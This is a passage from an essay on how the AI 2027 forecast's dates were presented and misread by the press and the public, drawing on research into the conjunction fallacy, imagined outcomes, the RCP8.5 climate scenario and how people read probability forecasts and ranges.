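Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". He was counting from the slow end, so this means a 1 in 5 chance that events move at least that quickly. Forecasters usually count from the earliest date, which would make it the 20th percentile. His description was useful because it gave readers a rough probability, but it appeared on a blog, not on the page that most people shared.

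Kokotajlo also brought up his later median in interviews, including one with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, and has said he didn't expect people to make such a big deal of the difference. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one commenter wrote that almost nobody associated with the project seemed to expect things to go as fast as the story. Another replied that their median was in the second half of 2028, but that the story's progression was close to their "modal timeline".

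Even a careful reader could still miss all of this and take a "best guess" called AI 2027 to be a prediction about 2027. The main page opens with "We predict", though that prediction is about the next decade, not 2027. Further down, Kokotajlo and colleagues give "predictive accuracy" as their goal. They also call the story one of many possible futures and admit that they have set themselves an impossible task, but readers cannot learn from either remark whether 2027 has a 60% chance or a 15% chance.

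### The response, and a misleading graph

The scenario drew more attention than its authors expected. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. In May 2025, the New York Times published Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The headline paired the year with the scenario's darkest outcome and omitted the probability of either.

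In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal published a long examination of the model behind the dates. The model extended the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, and estimated how long those tasks would have to become before AI could replace human programmers. Titotal objected that much of the model, especially the assumption that the trend might speed up, had very little empirical support.

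Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, defended the model as the least bad one available, conceded several mistakes and paid titotal $500 from a fund for corrections. One mistake involved a graph the team had posted on Twitter, which showed task length climbing until a superhuman coder appeared in March 2027. Lifland agreed that the curve did not closely represent the model's typical path, even among the runs that reached a superhuman coder in that month, and he apologised. The team had already chosen an early date for its story, and the graph showed people who wanted to check that date an untypical path to it.

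Titotal also pointed out that, after an update, the model's dates were years later than the story's. Lifland agreed that the new medians were 2029 and 2030, but added that the model still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Both descriptions were accurate, so a sceptic could cite the medians as evidence that the authors' own model contradicted their story, and the authors could answer that a 25% to 40% chance made it a serious possibility.

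In the same exchange, Lifland said he had considered adding a prominent warning that the timelines forecast depended on many intuitive choices as well as on measured trends. He hesitated because he thought the warning might lead readers outside his intellectual circle to dismiss the forecast as useless, though he considered it informative. He granted that this might be motivated reasoning. His worry is understandable, but it would apply to almost any honest account of uncertainty. He also noted that the forecast opened with a chart of three different sets of distributions, so anyone who opened it could see how widely the estimates varied.

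### November 2025: "officially postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. He gave his own as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as a retraction. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had criticised the scenario when it came out, and he now wrote that Kokotajlo agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods".

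Marcus was right that the forecast had moved. Kokotajlo's median was about two years later than in April, and a median around 2030 puts less than half of the probability before that year. But Marcus also wrote that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which runs until January 2029. Kokotajlo had never said that AGI was certain to arrive in 2027, and he had not ruled out its arrival that year or later in Trump's term. Early in 2026 Lifland still recalled Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 as 20%, the same chance Alexander had given for the whole team at the launch.

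Marcus's older criticism was better. He had written that the future could conceivably go exactly as the scenario described, but that this was very unlikely and some other course vastly more likely. The authors agree that the details are unlikely to be right. Lifland told AXRP, for example, that they had to pick specific goals for the story's AI, and that he thought their choice had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. They disagree with Marcus about whether very fast progress in the late 2020s is a remote possibility or one that governments should prepare for.

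On 22 November the authors added a note to the scenario's website "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their modal year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat longer. The words "somewhat longer" link to a web page about right-skewed histograms. The note corrects the main misreading, but it came more than seven months after publication, and its text includes neither the medians nor the probability the authors gave to 2027.

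### The newspaper reports of January 2026

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model with later dates, and in January several news outlets reported that the end of humanity had been delayed. The group responded by publishing a list of the outlets' errors, which fall into three categories.

The first mistake was to imply that the authors had been confident about 2027. The AI Futures Project says the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror did this. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), which is not on the group's list, made a similar mistake by calling 2027 a central estimate. That term fits a median, and Kokotajlo's median had been 2028.

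The second was to compare two different statistics. The group says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the date from the new model's single run using median inputs. The Washington Post also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median.

The third was to attribute Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The same four newspapers presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although an explanation at the top left identified the inputs as Lifland's. Lifland concluded that the newspapers made this mistake because Kokotajlo was better known, so the group changed the default.

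The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* shows how a fairly careful article can still mislead. It correctly called 2027 the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, and mentioned his uncertainty. But it also reported that the updated model put automated coding in the 2030s "rather than 2027" and gave 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence. Readers could not tell that only the earlier year was a mode, or that the new dates came from Lifland's inputs.

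The article put the delay at about three years. In the scenario, though, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, so 2034 implies a delay of more than six. Comparing each forecast with its own earlier version gives a clearer picture:

| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
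| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3 to 4 years |
| The scenario's superintelligence against the new model's, with Lifland's inputs | End of 2027 | 2034 | More than 6 years |

The modal years for early 2026 are rough because they are Lifland's spoken estimates for himself and Kokotajlo. They still show that the most likely year moved less than the median. This happened because the two forecasters had lowered the chance of a very early arrival and raised the chance of a late one.

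The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame. It says comparing its old modes with its new medians is wrong "but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In January 2026, a journalist could easily find one year for the old forecast in its title and another for the new forecast on the front page of the model's website, and the obvious thing to do was subtract one from the other.

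The error continued after the correction. In October 2026, Taylor Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on the small website Auton AI News, that Kokotajlo had revised his median in January from 2027 to 2034. Neither year was his median at the time Voss claimed. The article was also out of date, since Kokotajlo had already forecast even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 in August 2026.

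### Whether the most likely year was a fair choice

The authors argue that a scenario has to happen in some year, and that the most likely year is a reasonable choice as long as they are open about it. The co-author who defended Kokotajlo's final say limited this defence to cases where the most likely year falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast. 2027 passes that test, at least on Alexander's launch-day estimate, which put the story at about the 20th percentile.

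One argument for the mode is that it suits a story told step by step. Someone planning a project may find that the steps add up to four months and still tell a client to expect six, because something usually goes wrong. Six months is the better forecast, but the four-month plan is easier to follow and criticise because it doesn't include a delay that nobody can describe in advance.

An invented example shows the arithmetic behind this argument. Suppose AGI needs four more steps. Each has a 75% chance of finishing on schedule, and otherwise slips by one, two or three years with equal probability. The chance that everything finishes on schedule is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. No other year has a 20% chance, so the scheduled year is the most likely one. But there is a 68% chance of some delay, and the median arrival is two years late. A writer can depict the most likely year by following the schedule,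 but would have to invent a particular setback to set the story in the median year.

One critic replied that if delays are normal, a story without them describes unusually fast progress. That is a fair description of AI 2027, and Alexander wrote something close to it on launch day. The critic also found the choice of the modal year slightly disingenuous. The authors' medians included 2028 and 2031, so he would have expected a story set in 2029 or 2030. He feared that once 2027 had passed, many people would dismiss the authors as "always wrong" and miss their argument. A later date would still have sounded very soon to the general public and stayed relevant for longer.

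Others thought it prudent to warn people about a serious danger that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is under 50%. The co-author gave this argument some weight at the time, though he denies that the team chose 2027 to help the story spread. He has conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's.

The stronger complaint is that the title put the year in links, headlines and conversations, while the qualification was in a footnote. Lifland partly agrees. He told AXRP that the name "AI 2027" contributed to more focus on timelines than the team had anticipated, and that some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He still thinks the overall effect was good, because many readers came to believe, as he wanted, that AGI could arrive quickly.

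Using the most likely year is defensible in the story, because a detailed scenario needs a definite course of events and the team never hid its median forecasts. It is harder to defend in the title, which has no room for a probability and could have left out the date.

### November 2026: "in 2027 after all"

By 10 November 2026, Lifland and his AI 2027 co-authors all thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, the year in the title. Lifland's median for that milestone had previously been about 2030.

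The largest reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. (They seem to have worked on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74.) That put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%.

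The group then estimated SAR's arrival in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
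| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's existing model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last of these moves later when the group also requires the simulations to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026. Most of the methods give 2027, but they are not independent, because several depend on the same recent burst of progress at one company. Lifland and colleagues describe their analysis of why the earlier model failed as highly preliminary, and warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

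Their headline was "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It fits their forecasts better than the title AI 2027 did in April 2025, when 2027 was only the most likely of many years. They now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. But the headline still gives neither a probability nor the condition. The group put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, so at the lower end of that range it probably won't arrive by the end of 2027. The words "after all" also suggest that 2027 had been the prediction from the start, which is the misunderstanding they had spent a year correcting.

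Press coverage also simplified the forecasts. John Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), published by the defence news site Defense One, ran under a headline saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This is accurate about the early end of the forecasts but leaves out the rest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil with their estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. A few paragraphs later, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo may well believe both, but the second statement is easier to repeat and much stronger.

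Not everyone who studied the same evidence accepted the new date. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI does inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculated that the AI 2027 scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by more than 100 times, and that the gap at OpenAI had been widening since June. AI 2027 was always a fast scenario, but that is far from enough to explain a factor of 100. Naam's figures weaken any forecast that relies on AI soon handling long projects alone, though they don't directly refute METR's estimate, because AI could speed up research through many short tasks. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find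 that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration that METR attributed mostly to AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who gave SAR a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, agreed that timelines should shorten. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR had appeared by the end of 2028 without any slowdown. He worried that some people were already treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He considered it equally bad for a plan to assume that superintelligence can't arrive in 2027 or to have no fallback if it arrives later.

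## How a detailed dated scenario changes what readers think is likely

Each detail added to a story about the future makes the story less likely, because one more thing has to come true, but it can also make the story more convincing. AI 2027 described events month by month, including China's theft of a named company's AI, and many readers mistook a possible year for a prediction. Psychologists have studied this conflict between likelihood and persuasiveness since the 1970s, mostly using one- or two-sentence descriptions of invented people and events.

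Take an invented story in which AGI arrives in five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance that the story is right so far |
|---|---|
| By March 2027, an AI company automates most of its programming | 80% |
| The company puts the system to work on its own research | 64% |
| Research there speeds up at least fivefold | 51% |
| No government steps in | 41% |
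| By December 2027, the company has AGI | 33% |

If a scenario has five steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each one likely, even though the full scenario is unlikely.

That 33% is the probability of the story. AGI in 2027 is more likely than that, because it could also arrive by another route. If the forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 when the story fails, her total for 2027 is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.15, or about 43%. Suppose she adds that the head of the company resigns in June, which has a 10% chance and no effect on the research. The story's probability falls to about 3%, while the probability of AGI in 2027 stays at 43%. So a critic also makes a mistake by multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's details and concluding that its date is nearly impossible.

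### The conjunction experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people respect the rule behind this arithmetic, that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. In their best-known problem, they described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They called this the conjunction fallacy, and explained that people judge how well a description fits Linda rather than how many cases it covers. Training helped, but 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

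Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The more detailed scenario was therefore rated more than three times as likely, although it could come true in fewer ways. Students answered similarly when asked about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. They gave a 2.2% chance to a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% to one caused by an earthquake in California. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* uses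 the Istanbul result to argue that people who read futurists should notice how many details each prediction includes.

Much of a detailed scenario's added plausibility seems to come from details that look like causes. In another problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age described a second, unrelated man instead, the share fell to 29%. A scenario such as AI 2027 consists largely of causes, since each month's events are meant to explain the next month's.

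Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. A late arrival of AGI is the second kind of outcome, because a war, a chip shortage, a new law or a failed research idea could each delay it.

The forecasters in the Istanbul experiment may not have made a logical error. None of them saw both versions, so none contradicted himself. Those who read about Poland were shown a route to a diplomatic break that the others may not have thought of, and the others' estimate may have been too low for that reason. Similarly, someone who has never considered that AI might speed up AI research could read a scenario and be right to raise her probability of an early AGI. The experiment can't separate this kind of learning from the persuasive effect of a good story.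 This defence doesn't work for the Linda problem, where the 142 students compared the two statements side by side.

The error rates also overstate how often people make this error in daily life, because the psychologists designed their problems to produce it. In a later replication with 1,032 people, the effect appeared for Linda but not for a second character, James, so it seems to depend on the case.

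### Imagining an outcome

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they imagined, which had no additional effect.

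Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, and that imagining it makes this easier. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such experiments and proposed instead that people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true, then judge how well it fits the evidence. While doing so, they examine the alternatives less carefully. Koehler argued that any task requiring this temporary assumption raises confidence. If so, reading a story should raise it too, because a reader has to temporarily accept the story as true to follow it.

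The effect is well established for people who do the imagining themselves. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) lists experiments on elections, sport, psychiatric patients and people's expectations of their own success. In one of them, people who had explained a theory about social behaviour remained more confident in it a week later. Knowledge gives some protection, since people who knew more about baseball were less affected in the paper's own study of baseball predictions.

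None of these experiments measured people's beliefs before and after reading a long published scenario, so they are evidence of which way AI 2027 shifts its readers' beliefs, but not of how much. People reading a long scenario may also argue with it, skip parts of it or already hold a firm view.

### Why forecasters write scenarios anyway

Eli Lifland told AXRP that people often spoke of "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. Writing a scenario forces an author to work out the details, and sometimes the author finds that they aren't plausible together. The AI 2027 team spent a while trying to write a hopeful ending in which the world slows AI development long enough to be confident that its AI shares human goals. They couldn't find a realistic version because the politics it needed were too hard to believe, a problem that a probability curve for AGI's arrival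 would not have revealed. The slowdown in the published ending gains only a few months, and the people in it are lucky that this is enough.

Readers can also check a scenario early. Its dated claims about how fast AI speeds up research can prove wrong within the next twelve months, whereas a forecast with a median of 2030 and a long tail is compatible with almost anything that happens in that time.

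Lifland thinks scenarios feel more urgent than abstract arguments and are easier to read to the end. This helps authors who want to warn readers, but it probably comes from the same vividness that distorts readers' sense of probability.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate that probability. They also pointed out that vaguer forecasts can be less useful. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be worth more than one of 3% to 12%, even though the second is more likely to be right.

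Lifland described the same trade-off and a less obvious difficulty, which is that a story made entirely of the most likely steps can be unrealistically calm. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, yet an author who always chooses the most likely next month will never include one. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably should have had more strange events, though critics could then have picked out each one as improbable.

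### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate science has a longer record of what can happen when researchers publish a scenario without a probability. Around 2010, research groups prepared four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) for greenhouse gases so that climate modellers could run the same cases. They gave none of the four a probability. Each pathway is named for its extra heating by 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5, the highest, combines a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy.

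Modellers had a good reason to use the extreme case, RCP8.5, because a large change in climate is easier to distinguish from natural variation. But many papers and news reports called it "business as usual", which sounds like what will happen unless governments act. The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this habit in a 2020 Nature commentary, arguing that RCP8.5 was an unlikely worst case that would require about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They thought existing policies pointed to roughly 3°C of warming by then, compared with about 5°C in that scenario. They wanted researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome and to say more about how probable different scenarios are.

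Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied later that year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that RCP8.5 was still the most useful of the four pathways for planning up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters answered that this argument relied on uncertain land-use emissions, and that projected fossil fuel emissions were already well below the pathway. Another defence of RCP8.5 is that thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks could cause extreme warming even if emissions are lower. That is a good reason to study extreme warming, but not to call the pathway "business as usual".

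Some scenario developers object to assigning any probabilities, because emissions depend on political choices that the scenarios are supposed to inform. The objection has some merit, and it also applies to AI. But readers who were given no probability assumed one anyway, and it was far too high. In 2021, about a decade after the pathway came out, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, described the likelihood of such high-emission scenarios as low.

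### Do the proposed remedies work?

People who want to keep scenarios but prevent this misreading usually propose publishing several with different dates, giving each a probability, or leaving the year out of the title.

The first proposal has the best experimental support. In 1993 Hirt and Markman gave 115 baseball fans information about the seven teams in a division and asked most of them to explain how the Montreal Expos might finish first. Some then had to explain a win by another team as well. All of them estimated the Expos' chance:

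| What the fans explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64% |

One plausible alternative removed nearly all of the effect, but an alternative about the Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win, removed almost none. An author who publishes a story about 2027 should therefore expect little benefit from adding one about 2060 unless it is about as convincing.

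In an earlier experiment with two fictional football teams, a second explanation removed the bias even when it had the same team winning by a different margin. This is mildly encouraging for AI 2027, which has two endings partly because its authors worried that one would make them look too confident. However, both endings follow from the same intelligence explosion in 2027, and many readers still remembered a single year. The fans and students also wrote their own explanations, which takes more effort than reading someone else's. Publishing several scenarios may not be enough, since people treated RCP8.5 as the default even though it was one of a set of four.

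The evidence on whether attaching probabilities to a scenario helps readers is indirect. In one version of the heart-attack problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. 65% of students gave a higher answer to the second question. That share fell to 25% when the questions asked how many men out of 100, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. An author could similarly write that in 100 possible futures, AGI arrives by the end of 2027 in 43, and 33 of those 43 follow the story's five steps. The first number is more useful because a story as detailed as AI 2027 has almost no chance of coming true in full. It is unknown whether readers would remember either number after a gripping story.

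The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods for its own AI scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to consider each future and the decisions leading to it without ranking the futures. Its team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI automates AI research, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. They left out futures in which powerful models that anyone can download spread without large-scale misuse, which they considered less relevant to policy but not unlikely. A reader who treats the scenarios as a sample of what might happen would therefore overestimate the chance of misuse. Giving a probability for each group of scenarios would correct that.

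CFG gave its scenarios descriptive names without years, such as "The Plateau" and "Arms Race". The AI Futures Project has kept years in its titles and has since released AI 2040. Nobody seems to have tested the same scenario on readers under both kinds of title. RCP8.5 had no year in its name either, though readers misjudged its likelihood rather than its timing. Dropping the year from a title is still worth doing, since readers lose little if the dates are in the text.

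## How people read probabilities, ranges and time estimates

A forecaster can leave out the story and state only numbers, such as "a 50% chance of AGI by 2030" or "some time between 2027 and 2050". Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people interpret such statements, mostly using weather forecasts, election forecasts and estimates of how long ordinary things last. None of the experiments described here used a forecast about AI, so applying their results to AGI timelines is an inference.

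### A 30% chance of what?

American weather forecasts have included a probability of rain since 1965, and some meteorologists soon argued that the public didn't understand it. *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) pointed out that people might misunderstand either what 30% means or which event it applies to. In May 1979 the researchers gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students.

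Most respondents understood the probabilities. On two questions about what the percentage meant, 65% and 90% answered correctly. Most of the mistakes on the harder question came from people who thought a 20% chance meant rain on exactly 2 out of 10 such occasions. More of them misunderstood which event the forecast described. An official forecast gives the chance of measurable rain at any one point in the forecast area. Only 39% chose that meaning, while 56% thought the forecast gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Using words instead of a number didn't help, since only 28% correctly identified the event in "precipitation is likely today".

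*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) asked 750 people in five cities what the forecast in its title meant, and offered three answers: rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, rain for 30% of the time, or rain in 30% of the region. Meteorologists mean the first. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most popular answer in all four European cities was 30% of the time, and many people there rated the correct answer the least appropriate of the three. Experience with such forecasts made only a small difference. Most people chose a wrong answer both in Amsterdam, where forecasts had included the chance of rain since 1975, and in Athens, where the mass media had never reported it.

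According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, this happens because a probability for a single event leaves out which group of cases it describes, so people supply one themselves. They describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

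"A 50% chance of AGI by 2030" is at least as open to misreading as a chance of rain. A reader could think it means that by 2030 AI will do half of all human work, that developers will be halfway to AGI, or that half of the experts expect AGI by then. Several people in New York and Berlin misread a 30% chance of rain in the last way, explaining that 3 out of 10 meteorologists believed it would rain. This mistake may be especially tempting with surveys of many experts, such as those of AI Impacts. Their headline year comes from an average of the researchers' probability curves, so it could be the same even if all the researchers gave the same curve.

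Meteorologists can point to past days with similar conditions, but no past case resembles the first AGI. A forecaster can still say that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in 50 out of 100 possible futures. A young woman in Athens explained a rain forecast in much the same way: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

Stating the chance that an event won't happen also seems to help. The psychologist Susan Joslyn tested Americans' understanding of rain forecasts, and the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that only about half the population knows what a 20% chance of rain means. But fewer people mistook the percentage for an area or a length of time when the forecast also included the chance of no rain, as in "70% chance of rain and 30% chance of no rain". A forecaster could write "a 50%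 chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and a 50% chance that it comes later or never". The second part is redundant to anyone who understands probability, but it rules out reading the first as a prediction that AGI will be half finished by then.

These misreadings may do little harm in everyday life. The people in the five cities also said how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The averages were 56% for those who understood the forecast, 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area. Someone who sees a rain forecast every morning can learn roughly how to respond to a 30% chance of rain without being able to define it. Nobody can learn how to respond to an AGI forecast through repeated experience, because AGI will arrive at most once.

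### Ranges mistaken for two definite values

People who take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain 30% of the time are treating a possible event as certain. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) calls this the deterministic construal error, which means mistaking a statement about uncertainty for a statement of definite fact.

In experiments for *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (2013), participants saw a temperature forecast with the best estimate in the middle of a bracket whose ends marked an 80% interval. A prominent key explained each number. When asked for the most likely temperatures, 36% of participants gave the top of the bracket as the day's high and the bottom as the night's low. The researchers discovered this error by accident, and it led some participants to make worse decisions about whether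 to issue heat or freeze warnings.

The researchers tried broken lines, blurred ends, a key inside the forecast and a separate line showing how the temperature changed from day to night, but people made the error at about the same rate. Some made it even when the forecast gave a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, which meant they had to calculate the ends of the range themselves. When the researchers replaced the picture with text, 94% of participants correctly identified the day's high and the night's low. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) also found in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* that the error disappeared when they removed the picture.

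Weather websites often show a high and a low, so people expected to see them. Joslyn and Savelli also think that people prefer a definite reading because it gives them only one outcome to consider, and they suspect that the error could occur in any field. They didn't test this outside weather and climate, but dates may be prone to it too, because people usually write the dates of wars, reigns and building projects as a start year and an end year. In August 2026, Eli Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A reader could easily think this means AI will start replacing programmers in 2027 and finish in 2070.

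Even readers who know that the range describes uncertainty have to guess how likely the dates inside it are. Some people assume a bell curve. Others assume that every value is about equally likely. Joslyn and Savelli cite *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013) as evidence of the second assumption. Participants in that experiment saw ranges for the yearly rainfall of fictitious towns.

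Either assumption would badly distort Lifland's forecast. Both put the median in the middle of the range, which is early 2049, while his was January 2030. If every date in the range were equally likely, the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 would be

10% + 80% × (2.6 years / 43.3 years) ≈ 15%,

when he put it at 50%. His range therefore needs the median beside it, or a reader who understands percentiles perfectly well may still think that he expects the milestone two decades later than he does.

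Grounds and colleagues also found that when they asked people separately about the chances of a temperature inside the range and beyond it, the answers added up to more than 100%. These overestimates had no consistent relation to how well people used the forecast, which suggests that a range can be useful to someone who can't explain it.

### Winning chances mistaken for vote shares

An election forecaster can describe the same race by saying that a candidate will get about 55% of the vote or that she has an 87% chance of winning. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race as a vote share, a chance of winning, or both. The candidate in the forecast shared most of the respondent's political views. The table gives the average answers of people who saw only one of the two figures, in the version where she was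 furthest ahead.

| Forecast shown | Vote share people expected | Chance of winning people gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw a candidate's chance of winning expected a landslide. Across all versions of the race, 8.6% of those who saw only the chance of winning estimated a vote share within one percentage point of that number, probably because they had confused the two. People who saw only the vote share almost never made the reverse mistake. Seeing the chance of winning also made people about 7% more certain of who would win.

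Westwood and colleagues conclude that such forecasts confuse many people and make elections look less competitive. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs qualifying, because people who saw the 87% figure still underestimated the candidate's chance, putting it at 70%. Those who saw the vote share underestimated it much more. Half of them also saw a two-point margin of error, which would normally make victory almost certain for a candidate on 55%, but seeing it had no effect on their answers. People who saw the chance of winning had a better idea of who would win, but were less accurate about the margin of victory.

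In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a voting game for money. Voting cost $1, and each player gained $2 if her team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Players were 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points from even odds, and 6.9 points less likely when it was 40 points from even. This held whether or not they were good with numbers. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect, but it ranged only from 40% to 60%, so the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

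A high probability of AGI by some date could cause the same two problems. A reader who sees "90% by 2050" might picture AI doing 90% of all jobs, mistaking the chance that AI will pass a threshold for a measure of how far it will go. She might also decide that the outcome is settled. As with an election, and unlike the weather, people who hear an AGI forecast can affect what happens. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, for example, assumed no deliberate slowdown, and a reader who took it as settled would have less reason to support one. We can't infer the size of this effect for AGI from its size in a game with $1 votes.

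### "Can", "will" and how long something takes

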